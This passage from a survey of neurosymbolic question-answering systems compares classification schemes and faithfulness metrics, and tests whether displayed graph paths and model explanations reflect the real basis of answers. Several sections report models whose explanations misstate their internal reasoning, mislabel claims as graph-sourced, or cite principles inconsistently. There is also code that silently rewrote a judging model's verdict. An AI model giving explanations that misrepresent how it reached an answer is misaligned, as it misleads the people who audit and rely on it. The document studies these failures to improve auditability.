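A stricter design keeps the decisive facts away from the model. To tell Nora about the application fee, the model writes the words before and after a gap, and the rules insert "CHF 250". The program rejects the model's words if they contain a digit. Handschuh and colleagues have not measured this design, but they report results from a looser version, an emergency alert generator that a team built at a hackathon. When an 8-billion-weight model filled in templates, 99% of 120 alerts contained the official hazard name and all the facts word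 for word, compared with 45% when the same model translated the alerts freely.

Rule engines can also explain why something is missing from an answer, which a reasoning path can't do. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes a system that filters a patient's genetic variants, keeping 55 of 5,628,753 in one example. For each variant, it records the rules it tried, the values involved and the rule that decided the outcome, so a geneticist can look up why a variant was rejected.

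### A clinical explanation engine

Das (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, applies the idea to diagnosis. An earlier program by Das compares a patient's findings with a clinical knowledge graph and computes a score for each of three diseases: dengue, malaria and influenza. The explanation engine takes these scores as given. It turns the findings into facts and applies rules such as:

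- If a finding is critical for the disease and nobody has measured it, the critical evidence is incomplete.
- If the critical evidence is incomplete and the policy lists a test for it, recommend that test.

The engine distinguishes between whether a finding was measured, how completely the graph can represent it, and whether it supports the disease. For example, patient 152's thickened blood and slightly low platelet count supported dengue. The patient's white blood cell count had been measured but added no support, and the engine didn't treat it as missing. Nobody had run the tests that detect the virus itself, so those could still be recommended. Each step of the trace stores its premises, the rule's identifier, the conclusion and the reason.

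Das ran the checks on 20,160 traces, one per disease for each of 6,720 patients. Every trace was complete, meaning that all the required fields were filled in. Das concludes that the results establish "structural and implementation auditability, not clinical correctness or utility". The study did not compare recommendations with patients' outcomes, and according to a revised version, doctors reviewed only the policy on tests, treatment and urgent cases. The trace also begins after an earlier program has calculated the disease scores, so it shows that dengue scored 0.4993 for patient 152 but not how that score was calculated.

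A language model may reword the finished report, under instructions not to add diagnoses, tests or drugs. Das's evaluation used a fixed template for all the reports, so it did not test whether a model would stick to the rules' conclusions.

An experiment in the revised version shows that a tidy trace can contain bad advice. Das deliberately blurred the distinction between findings that the graph represents only partly and findings that nobody has measured, then reran the rules on 90 traces. The recommendations changed in 20 of them. In ten dengue traces, oral fluids and rest replaced the recommendation for urgent review. A separate validator caught all 450 faults that Das planted in the traces, such as an unknown rule or an invented test, but it checks only whether a trace is consistent with the encoded rules, so it cannot detect a mistake in how someone encoded the blood count.

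### Brittleness and coverage

Symbolic systems are usually criticised for failing when a question goes beyond what someone encoded. Barua calls them brittle where knowledge is incomplete, noisy or in ordinary language, and says the labour of writing everything down in logic, the "knowledge engineering bottleneck", held back the expert systems of earlier decades. Das's engine, for example, would give a patient with typhoid three traces that could all be complete, though none would be about typhoid.

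A language model removes part of this difficulty, because it can match a question's wording to the graph's relations. But translating the question doesn't add facts to the graph, so if a director's nationality is missing, the query still can't find it.

A second reply is that models can help write the rules. In five runs, Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft a rule from a sentence of policy. A program tested each draft and returned the errors, and every run ended with a rule that passed six hidden test cases. They insist that a person decide whether to adopt such a rule. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) reports that earlier programs learn short lists of rules from data, and that these lists can compete with opaque models while being much easier to inspect, though workflows for maintaining them remain underdeveloped.

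Models are less useful for checking large rule bases. Handschuh and colleagues planted faults in sets of rules, and simple automatic checks found every structural fault. When a set of 64 rules included one that could never apply, models reviewing the equivalent code or prompts found it in only two or three cases out of ten.

In some settings, written rules improve a model's coverage. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), a language model given a plain list of danger signs had a recall of 0.565, missing over two fifths of the emergencies. Recall rose to 0.837 when the clinicians' decision rules were spelled out. An auditable design called TRACE was slightly faster and reached 0.810, a difference too small to be meaningful on that data, but it still missed about a fifth of the emergencies.

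For easy cases, the combination may not be worth the extra money. On a clean case with five documents, Handschuh and colleagues found that a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the combination. They also cite a hackathon project that answered questions about statistics, in which rules alone did as well as a 70-billion-parameter model on the main test set.

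Handschuh and colleagues also suggest having the rules answer the questions they can and passing the rest to a model or a person. For this to work, the engine has to distinguish "no" from "unknown", so somebody must declare which lists are complete. Nora's university can declare its own admissions list complete, so if her name isn't on it, the engine can conclude that she has no place. If Spielberg's nationality were missing from a film graph, the engine would return "unknown" and pass the question on, and any answer from the model would come without a proof.

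## How well the six types fit these systems

Kautz's main examples were a Go program, a system that answers questions about pictures, and a network that integrates functions. None of these uses a knowledge graph, so placing the graph systems takes some interpretation. The table applies Kautz's definitions to each design. Its last column shows what makes the final choice among the candidate answers, because this isn't clear from the type alone.

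| Design | Closest type | Reason | What picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph retrieval, including GraphRAG | 1, symbolic Neuro symbolic | The network reads text and writes text, and the graph only changes the text it reads | The model |
| Search run by a program, such as Think-on-Graph | 2, Symbolic[Neuro] | The program runs the search and calls the model to score the options | Usually the model |
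| Rule engine with a model on both sides, as in the admissions office | 2, Symbolic[Neuro] | The rules call the model to read the message and word the reply | The rules |
| Translation into SPARQL | 3, Neuro \| Symbolic | The model writes a query and the database works out the answer | The database |
| Training on questions built from graph paths | 4, Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Paths become training examples | The model |
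| Embeddings trained with a penalty for broken rules | 5, Neuro_{Symbolic} | Rules constrain the network's vectors | Distances between vectors |
| Agent that decides when to search, such as Search-on-Graph-R1 | 6, Neuro[Symbolic] | The model calls the graph as a tool | The model |
| Constrained decoding | No clear place | A program blocks tokens while the network writes | A larger model |

Reasoning on Graphs fits three of the six types. Its developers trained the model on knowledge graph paths (type 4), a program runs the plans that the model writes (type 3), and the model then answers from text in its prompt (type 1).

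### The hard cases

*Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, by Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, extends Kautz's types to generative AI and classifies RAG and GraphRAG as type 1, because these systems encode text as vectors, transform the vectors and write text. This puts graph retrieval in the same class as a chatbot with no graph. The classification describes the network correctly but leaves out the graph, which is the part a reader can check.

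Hamilton and colleagues were stricter about type 1. They counted a study only if its input came from an explicit representation such as rules or a knowledge graph, and they conceded that a critic could still call this "good old fashioned feature engineering". They also required the neural and symbolic parts to interact, so that one informs the other. Graph retrieval meets this requirement because the triples inform what the model writes, so it is neurosymbolic by their definition, though it belongs to the one type that Kokel wouldn't call neurosymbolic.

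The agent, by contrast, fits the notation better than the idea behind it. In Search-on-Graph-R1, the network chooses when to query the graph and continues with the result, as in Neuro[Symbolic]. But Kautz intended the symbolic engine to do combinatorial search, while the agent's tool only looks up triples and the network does all the searching.

Kautz has since described a less demanding standard, in a 2024 talk titled *Neuro-symbolic AI, or Are We Already There?* and its companion article, *Tools Are All You Need*. In the talk's abstract, Kautz argues that giving a language model formal reasoning tools is enough for a "base-level integration" of Type I and Type II reasoning, which here mean fast and slow thinking, not the first two types on Kautz's list. The tools named there are theorem provers and planners, and a graph lookup is neither. An agent that calls an OWL reasoner or a rule engine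 would meet this standard. A SPARQL query falls between a lookup and these tools. For the Oscar question, the database has to match 97 winners with their directors and the directors with their nationalities, which is more than a lookup but far easier than a planning problem.

A system can also change type from one question to the next. Whenever Think-on-Graph's search fails, the model answers from its parametric knowledge, and the system becomes an ordinary type 1 network.

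Constrained decoding is harder still, because the program and the network both work on every token. Four of the types fit part of what happens:

- The tree of allowed paths gives the network's output a fixed structure, as in Neuro_{Symbolic}. But the program builds a new tree for each question, and the network's weights never absorb it.
- The beam search explores the tree and uses the network's probabilities as scores, much as AlphaGo's search does in Symbolic[Neuro].
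- The small model writes a marker to open a path, which could count as a network calling a program, as in Neuro[Symbolic].
- The program and the network take turns, as in Neuro | Symbolic.

Symbolic[Neuro] fits best, since the program determines which continuations are allowed and the network only ranks them. Once the path is complete, the program no longer restricts the model, which writes its provisional answer freely.

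### Surveys that disagree

Researchers who classify neurosymbolic systems run into the same trouble. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) reviews methods that mostly predict missing triples and sorts them into three groups of its own: methods that apply logic first and then train embeddings, methods that train embeddings under logical constraints, and methods that learn rules from the graph. It matches the constrained embeddings mostly to types 5 and 6, and the other two groups mostly to types 3 and 4.

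A program might apply the rule "a father's father is a paternal grandfather" to a graph, add the resulting triples, and then train TransE on the enlarged graph. DeLong and colleagues treat this as logic followed by embeddings, so it resembles type 4 or type 3. Bougzime and colleagues put missing-link prediction in type 6, Neuro[Symbolic], along with graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes. That is hard to reconcile with Kautz's definition of type 6, because a trained TransE model makes predictions by adding vectors and never calls a symbolic engine.

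Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of type 6. DeLong and colleagues describe it as neural engines that can reason logically at certain points, and this description doesn't require a separate symbolic program. Bougzime and colleagues describe a separate engine inside a neural system, but they also count systems as type 6 when a graph only supplies the relationships.

Sources disagree most about how to classify systems in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a solver works out the answer. By Kautz's definitions they belong in type 3, like translation into SPARQL. Bougzime and colleagues use one such system, RAG-Logic, as an example of type 1, although it has a module that translates the problem into formulas and another that checks their logical consistency. Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue of ways to couple models with rules lists Logic-LM, a well-known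 system of this kind, beside Symbolic[Neuro] in a table but groups it with Neuro[Symbolic] elsewhere.

All four placings are defensible, because the bracket notation depends on which part calls the other. In practice, an ordinary script usually sends the question to the model and passes the formula it writes to the solver. The program can be seen as the caller because it runs both steps, or the model can, because it writes the formula. AlphaGo had no such ambiguity, since its network only returned numbers.

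### Does the type predict how well a system explains itself?

Bougzime and colleagues rated eight architectures on seven criteria. They made the eight by splitting some of Kautz's types and adding one in which several networks exchange results through a symbolic function. They asked three yes-or-no questions per criterion and supported each "yes" with a published paper. For interpretability, they asked whether the system is transparent, whether it explains its outputs and whether someone can trace how it reached them.

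All eight architectures got three yeses and a rating of High, even type 4, which includes Lample and Charton's network, a system that outputs an integral without showing any steps. Identical scores don't help someone choose a design. The evidence is also weak. The added architecture scored best overall, with a yes on all 21 questions, but five of those yeses cite papers on the language models Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1. Bougzime and colleagues themselves say that standard models of this kind are not neurosymbolic, because a learned router chooses which parts of the network to use, without symbolic rules.

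Hamilton and colleagues counted instead of rating. They searched a database of academic papers, an archive of language-processing research and several conference proceedings for work from the previous three years that combined neural and symbolic methods. The initial query returned 21,462 results. Filtering by publisher left 1,902, and two researchers read through all of them, first separately and then with a shared glossary, because they had agreed only modestly on what counted. The final 59 studies each built a new system that took text as input. For each one, they recorded whether its own authors reported meeting five goals:

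- reasoning
- coping with data unlike the training data
- interpretability
- learning from less data
- transferring to new domains

The reviewers concluded that "we are not there yet" in achieving the promised benefits. One study reported all five benefits, and 12 reported none. Reasoning was the most common, with 34 studies reporting it, while 20 reported interpretability. They found the interpretability result especially disappointing for question answering, the most frequent task, because someone who gets an answer would hope to learn why.

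They saw "no obvious pattern" between a system's type and the goals it met. In their abstract, however, they credit systems that compile logic into the network (types 4 and 5) with meeting the most goals. Those systems ranked third of four groups by goals met per study. The counts for interpretability are too small, and depend too much on the studies' own claims, to favour any type.

Sorting the systems by whether they reasoned explicitly, with rules or logic applied during or after training, gave a slightly clearer result. Explicit systems met 37.8% of the possible goals and implicit ones 29.4%, and about half of the explicit group mentioned interpretability. Systems built on knowledge graphs almost always reasoned implicitly, by turning the graph into vectors, so their reasoning is hard to read even though the graph is easy to read. The review predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the newer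 designs that put the triples in a prompt.

The newer designs also suggest that a system's type is a poor guide to how explainable it is. Type 2 contains both Think-on-Graph, which relies on scores that nobody can explain, and the admissions engine, which can prove its decision from stored facts. Systems of two different types can also run the same SPARQL query and return the same result. The system is Neuro | Symbolic if a script sends every question to a translator, and Neuro[Symbolic] if a chatbot decides when to run the query.

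Which component picks the answer matters more. If a database or a set of rules picks it, a reader can find the condition that excluded Hooper, but if the model picks it, the record shows only the candidates and the choice.

A system's type does help readers find the step that lacks an explanation. In Symbolic[Neuro], that step is each call to the neural model, so someone reading a Think-on-Graph log knows to distrust the model's scores. In Neuro | Symbolic, the risk is a bad translation, which a person can check before looking at the result. In Neuro[Symbolic], the risk is that the model may look up the wrong thing or misuse what it retrieves. In a type 4 network, readers can't isolate such a step because training has merged the rules into the weights.

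### Classifying on other grounds

In *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, Schmid questions whether most of these systems need a type at all. Nearly every complex AI system now consists of separate interacting modules, so Schmid treats modularity as a general design principle, not a way of combining neural and symbolic AI. The resulting taxonomy covers only systems that fuse the two or convert one representation into the other. It would exclude most of the designs in the table except the embeddings. That may be reasonable for theory, but it leaves out the systems whose symbolic part a reader can inspect.

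A 2024 roadmap by Shirui Pan and colleagues classifies combinations of language models and knowledge graphs by whether the graph improves the model, the model improves the graph, or each improves the other. This separates two stages that Kautz's types don't distinguish. In GraphRAG, the model helps build the graph by extracting triples from documents, and the graph then helps the model answer questions. The extraction stage deserves its own label because false triples enter the graph there. But nearly all the question-answering systems fall into the roadmap's first group, which puts Think-on-Graph, Search-on-Graph-R1 and a plain list of retrieved triples together.

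"Boxology" is a notation for drawing how a system works. Frank van Harmelen and Annette ten Teije introduced it in 2019, and later researchers extended it, most recently to language models. Rectangles stand for data or symbols, hexagons for models, ovals for processes and triangles for people. A drawing of Reasoning on Graphs would show a question, a model that turns it into a plan, a program that turns the plan into paths, and a model that turns the paths into an answer. Kautz's types cannot show that sequence or the person who checks the result.

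The drawings leave out control, though. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce one for AlphaGo that runs from data through machine learning to symbols, and then through reasoning to more symbols. It doesn't show that the search calls the network repeatedly, which the label Symbolic[Neuro] does convey. Handschuh and colleagues, who draw all their own designs in boxology, had to add dashed arrows to show which part sends requests to the other. They also find that the notation can't distinguish a fact generated by the model from one that has passed the rules, or show how many times a loop may repeat.

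### A definition in mathematics

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, want a definition strict enough to calculate with. They follow a narrower tradition, in which neurosymbolic AI means neural learning joined to logical reasoning in a principled way. Their formula for what such a system computes is

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical sentence, and ω is one possible state of the world, a way of assigning values to the basic statements. The logic function l picks out the states that satisfy the sentence. The belief function b, usually a neural network, assigns a weight to each state. The measure m specifies how to add up the states, and if there are finitely many, the integral is an ordinary sum.

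Take the sentence "this director worked with Firth or Day-Lewis, and is American". Suppose a network gives the three basic statements probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 and treats them as independent. There are eight states, and the sentence is true in three of them:

| Worked with Firth | Worked with Day-Lewis | American | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
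| No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 |

The total, 0.728, is the probability that the director qualifies. A reader can see that nearly all of it comes from Day-Lewis and that the three starting probabilities are unexplained.

De Smet and De Raedt's definition gives an exact formula for how a system combines uncertainty with logic, which Kautz's types don't describe. The formula also shows that systems with different names do closely related calculations. Logic tensor networks, for example, assign all belief to a single state in which statements have degrees of truth. De Smet and De Raedt place their definition closest to Neuro | Symbolic, because it keeps both the neural and symbolic parts intact.

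The strictness of the definition limits its coverage. Their table fits 26 systems to the formula, and none of them pairs a large language model with a graph. Think-on-Graph has no logical sentence to evaluate. Translation into SPARQL produces something like one, but the model's uncertainty is about which query to write, while the formula deals with uncertainty about the facts. Someone could perhaps stretch the definition to cover these systems, but we wouldn't learn much about them by doing so.

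### Scales and coupling patterns

Chiatti and colleagues replace types with four scales, whose initials spell RAIL. The reasoning scale runs from similarity judgements inside a network to formal logic. The assurances scale runs from no requirements on the output to guarantees built into the design. The interfacing scale runs from raw vectors to formal symbols, and covers both what a person can tell the system and what the system can explain to a person. The learning scale runs from fixed, hand-written knowledge to systems that revise their own knowledge.

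Constrained decoding has a place on the RAIL scales, around the middle of Assurances, with other methods that assign zero probability to forbidden outputs. The scales can also separate methods that share a type. Embeddings and AnyBURL, a program that learns readable rules from a graph, both predict missing triples, which would put both in Bougzime and colleagues' type 6. The scales distinguish them because AnyBURL reasons explicitly, with rules that people can inspect, while embeddings reason by distance and are hard to interpret. Chiatti and colleagues add that a program could improve the assurances of either method by deleting predictions that break the ontology.

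Interfacing is separate from Reasoning and Assurances, so a system can score well on correctness and badly on explanation. No single type number can express that difference. But the scales have no units, and Chiatti and colleagues call their treatment qualitative and say it still needs formal definitions and metrics. Two people could easily put the same system at different points.

The most detailed alternative, from Handschuh and colleagues in October 2026, groups thirteen patterns by what passes between the model and the rules, which side controls the other, how the model takes part in the reasoning, and how the system keeps knowledge over time. In their comparison, four of the patterns match no Kautz type. In one of these four, a checker returns an error and the model tries again. SPARQL-LLM uses this loop to repair its queries.

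Handschuh and colleagues' most useful addition for explanation is a list of couplings that look sound but aren't. In one hackathon system, code outside the rules rewrote a judging model's replies before they reached the rules, and recorded a "yes" when the model couldn't be reached. The rules were then applied correctly to a verdict that no model had given, and the proof omitted the step that decided the case. They call this a Silent Rule Override. In a Decorative Check, a program tests something, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, and records the result but accepts the claim regardless. Neither fault changes a system's Kautz type, but both make its record misleading.

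The catalogue is narrower than Kautz's list, however. It deliberately leaves out agents in which the model controls the process, rules compiled into a network, and training itself, which account for three rows of the table at the start of this section's comparison. Kautz's types have a place for each of these, which is largely why people still use them. Handschuh and colleagues still use Kautz's brackets to explain how their own designs differ. In their systems the rules call the model, Symbolic[Neuro], whereas in most published systems the model calls a solver or a tool, Neuro[Symbolic].

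## Whether the displayed path is the reason for the answer

A supporting path is a good reason to believe an answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it, since models can answer many of the questions in these sets from their training. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to reason over graph paths. It answered 65.6% of CWQ questions correctly with graph paths in its prompt and 56.5% without them. On WebQSP, the figures were 87.1% and 76.6%. Most of the correct answers given with a path would probably have been the same without it.

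*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fetched the graph only when the model seemed to need it. A small network predicted from the question alone whether the language model could answer unaided. With this filter, the system used the graph for only 32% of questions, yet its accuracy on correct graphs fell only from 60.9% to 59.5%. For the other 68%, a path displayed beside the answer would have explained little about how the model reached it. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites a study by Ahmad and Khan with a similar finding. Removing graph retrieval left the word-overlap scores intact, but the answers no longer had evidence that a reader could trace.

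### Tracing where the answer came from

Some systems log enough to show which part settled the answer. Liu and colleagues used such records in August 2026 to define the Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR), which gives each answer a weight:

- 1 if a query on the graph returned the answer and the model added nothing from parametric knowledge
- 0.5 if the graph supplied part of the result, such as a list of candidates, and the model settled the rest
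- 0 if the model answered from parametric knowledge alone

The rate is the average weight over N questions, where aᵢ is the category of answer i:

KGR = (1/N) Σᵢ w(aᵢ)

A second score, Faithful-F1, combines this with accuracy:

Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

Suppose a system answers ten questions, six by query, two by letting the model filter a list of candidates, and two from memory. Its KGR is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.7. If its F1 is 0.6, its Faithful-F1 is 0.42.

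The table gives the scores with GPT-4.1-mini, out of 100.

| System | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP KGR | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | CWQ KGR | CWQ Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no graph | 47.7 | 0 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

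On CWQ, the two older agents fall back on the model's memory so often that their F1 is a poor measure of what the graph contributes. Even the best system has a KGR of only 69.1 there, so between 31% and 62% of its answers involved the model's memory, depending on how many were partly grounded. On the 500 CWQ questions with an extra condition, moving to the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised the system's KGR from 61.9 to 77.3, but its Hits@1 by less than two points. The newer model completed more of its searches, and the older model seems to have already been supplying many of the same answers from memory.

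The rate measures which route an answer took, not whether the route was right, so a query that searches for Oscar nominees instead of winners still earns full weight. Think-on-Graph's score of 56.5 on WebQSP also looks generous. A language model writes all of its answers after reading the paths, which seems to fit the middle category, and a system with all its answers in that category would score 50. Liu and colleagues must therefore have counted at least 13% of Think-on-Graph's answers as coming entirely from the graph.

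Another flaw of Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages. If a system answers five questions by querying the graph and five from memory, and gets five of the ten right, its Faithful-F1 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whether the five right answers came from the graph or from memory. Multiplying each answer's weight by its own F1 before averaging would give 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Labels on each claim

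Wu and colleagues trained a small model to report the source of each step in its reasoning. They first gave a larger Qwen model each training question with the correct answer and some paths from the graph. The larger model wrote out a chain of reasoning, labelled each step as taken from the graph or inferred, and marked whether each path had helped. The small model then learned to write labelled reasoning of the same kind. For the Oscar question, it might label the step from Day-Lewis to Spielberg as coming from the graph and "Spielberg is American" as inferred.

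The labels were checked on 300 test questions where the model had used both kinds. With the labels removed, GPT-6 Sol was asked whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

| Model's label | Paths support the claim | Paths don't support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,414 (81%) | 331 (19%) | 1,745 |
| Inferred | 212 (26%) | 602 (74%) | 814 |

On average, the labels largely reflect the source of each claim, as Wu and colleagues conclude. But 331 of the 933 unsupported claims (35%) had the label "from the graph", so a reader who trusted that label and checked only the inferred steps would miss them.

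A justified label also shows only that the claim matches a path, and the model could have produced the same fact from memory. This is a real worry because the small model learned from reasoning that a larger model wrote when it already had the correct answer. People who reviewed 150 of these examples found the reasoning sound and correct in 86% of the WebQSP sample and 83% of the CWQ sample, which is reassuring about the logic but doesn't show where an answer came from.

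The labels didn't improve accuracy either. With graph paths in the prompt, a version of the model without labels scored slightly higher, 88.1 against 87.1 on WebQSP and 68.1 against 65.6 on CWQ. Labels matter more when the prompt mixes paths from the graph with similar-looking paths the model made up. But the program can label the paths it fetched, so the model doesn't have to.

Another approach is to have the model quote the triples it used and let a program look them up. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, did this with 50 triples in each prompt, and about 91% of the quoted triples matched one of them. When Canedo replaced the triples that didn't lead to the answer with unrelated ones, accuracy stayed the same but the share of matching quotations fell to 89%. A system can therefore cite worse evidence without its accuracy falling.

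### Changing the evidence

Changing a triple and asking the question again can show whether the answer depended on that triple, which logs and labels can't show. Graphs suit this test well because each fact is a separate line.

If a model gives the same answer after a triple is deleted, it may still have used the path the first time and then relied on memory. Replacing the triple with a conflicting one makes the model choose between the graph and its memory. *FIDES* (2026), which tests retrieval from ordinary documents, uses questions whose answers the model strongly remembers and edits the passages to contradict them. It notes that ordinary question sets do not separate whether the system found good evidence from whether the model followed it.

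GRACE applies both kinds of change to graphs. Pham and colleagues made five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions on Wikidata. The question and its four answer choices stayed the same, and one choice was always "Insufficient information to answer". Their example is "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" The scores are for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, which was always given the graph.

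| Graph | Expected answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Euro | 60.9% |
| Extra entities of the same type as the answer | Euro | 59.3% |
| Extra entities with many connections | Euro | 59.9% |
| A necessary triple removed | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Answer replaced with "French franc" | French franc | 42.4% |

The graph with the franc supports its answer as fully as the intact graph supports its own, so a model that relied only on the graph would score about the same on both. This model scored 18.5 points lower on the altered graphs. A good part of its success on intact graphs therefore seems to come from the graph matching what the model had already learned. The result for removed triples probably makes the model look better than it is, because about 99% of those graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", a clue that a real gap might not leave.

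Pham and colleagues also marked the triples that looked relevant to the question. This raised accuracy on every graph that still supported an answer, by 7.6 points on those with a replaced answer. On graphs missing a necessary triple, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%, because the remaining triples were still relevant and the model treated them as sufficient. A reader shown relevant triples could make the same mistake. Accuracy on these graphs rose to 67.9% when the system separately estimated whether the whole graph was sufficient and refused to answer if the estimate was low, but it then also refused some questions that the graph did answer.

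Canedo made a cruder change, replacing all 50 triples with those from an unrelated question. The test covered 125 questions and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge as well, the average F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. F1 was still 0.551 on questions the model could answer without any graph but 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all the answers that were still correct had come from memory.

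With a prompt to answer "using only the provided facts", the same replacement lowered F1 from 0.579 to 0.005. The instruction evidently makes answers depend much more on the graph. Canedo could not measure how much it hurts performance when the triples are correct, because it also changes the format of the answers, and the scoring program is sensitive to format.

The models also differed widely. With the looser prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the wrong triples and 0.334 with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 0.027 with the wrong ones. The prompts for the two conditions differed slightly, so small differences mean little. The same path from the same pipeline is therefore better evidence of why the model gave its answer with some models than with others.

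Earlier, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models have even more trouble when they must combine an altered fact with something they remember. For example, to answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Their main test used yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with common knowledge. They scored 60 to 75% when the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, and little better than chance when it contradicted common knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples helped a lot with new facts but barely helped with contradictions.

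Some of these questions would puzzle a careful person too. One gives the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asks whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The test is also harder than reading a complete path, where every step is in the prompt. It most resembles the case in which Think-on-Graph's path stops at Anthony Albanese and the model supplies his party from memory.

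In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave models problems that contain all the premises, so the models did not need to recall facts. The prompt told them to ignore whether the premises were true. Even so, accuracy across 11 models averaged 72% when the content fitted common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. Asking the model beforehand whether the conclusion was believable halved the gap to 7 points.

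The gap depended on the logical form and didn't grow with the number of steps. It was small for plain if-then chains but more than 30 points for some forms that involve "not". A graph path is a chain of positive statements, so the Oscar question should be safer than one like "Which directors have never worked with a winner?" Most of these models are now old, but in November 2026 GRACE found the same tendency to rely on memory in a newer one.

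### What a model's own explanations are worth

Many systems show a model's explanation beside the path, or have the model write the path. Research on model explanations without graphs is therefore relevant to these systems, and its findings are mixed on whether such explanations give the actual reason for an answer.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) studied two-hop questions, which have the same structure as a graph path. For example, to name the country of origin of the director of *Persona*, a model can go from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. The model answered each question and then explained its answer. A second model picked out the intermediate entity, such as Bergman, from the explanation. Bhan and colleagues then searched the first model's internal states for that entity, using a technique that gets a model to describe a vector in words.

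When the answer was correct, the entity named in the explanation appeared in the model's internal states 48 to 69% of the time, depending on the model. In one example, the model answered correctly and gave the linguist Morris Halle as the link, while its internal states pointed to Noam Chomsky. The entity that actually connects the two facts appeared in the internal states for only 48 to 65% of correct answers. The models may have learned to associate the first entity directly with the answer. In such a case, a path through Bergman would be valid and supporting, but it would describe a step the model hadn't taken.

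These models were small and answered only 7 to 22% of the questions correctly, and failing to find Bergman doesn't prove he isn't there. In Anthropic's Dallas experiment, by contrast, changing the intermediate state did change the answer. Models evidently take the intermediate step only some of the time, and the explanation looks the same either way.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a different question, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without having read the explanation. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation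 delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

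But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because an explanation can misdescribe a model's internal steps and still predict its behaviour well. Prediction is the more useful standard for someone deciding whether to rely on a system again, and it suits graph paths. If the path is the reason for the answer, a reader should be able to change a triple and predict that the answer will change to match. On the GRACE graphs in which the answer was replaced, that prediction would have been wrong 58% of the time.

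### Answers that a program computes

When a database or a rule engine computes the answer, the model's memory can't fill in for a missing fact. Without the triple joining Day-Lewis to Spielberg, the SPARQL query on the toy graph returns nothing. The record is faithful by construction because the query and the matching triples produced the result. The same is true of the rules in the admissions office, and of Compositional Chain-of-Relations when its final query returns the answer.

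The model's memory can still affect the answer, both when the model writes the query and when it words the result. A model that recalls Spielberg as the answer could name him in the query or choose relations that happen to lead to him. His name is easy to see in the query, but a biased choice of relations isn't, and the query doesn't record why the model chose those relations. The model can also change the result when wording it, which is why Handschuh and colleagues check the sentence against the decision.

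Reasoning on Graphs, GraphRAG, Think-on-Graph and Search-on-Graph-R1 have no such guarantee, because in all of them a language model reads the evidence and then writes the answer. Constrained decoding doesn't provide one either, because the larger model that reads the paths can still answer from memory. Developers of these systems can tell the model to use only the supplied facts, and can rerun questions with altered triples to see how often the answer changes to match. For a three-hop path, altering each triple in turn takes three extra runs. That would be practical for an important answer, and the reader would learn more from it than from another paragraph of explanation by the model.

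Nobody can run this test when the facts are in the model's weights, as in the medical model that Kansal and Jha trained, because the prompt contains no triple to change.

### Whether readers catch the mistakes

Even a faithful path helps only if people check it and are willing to overrule the system when the path looks suspicious. Someone who sees the path to Hooper, for example, has to notice that nothing in it shows he is American.

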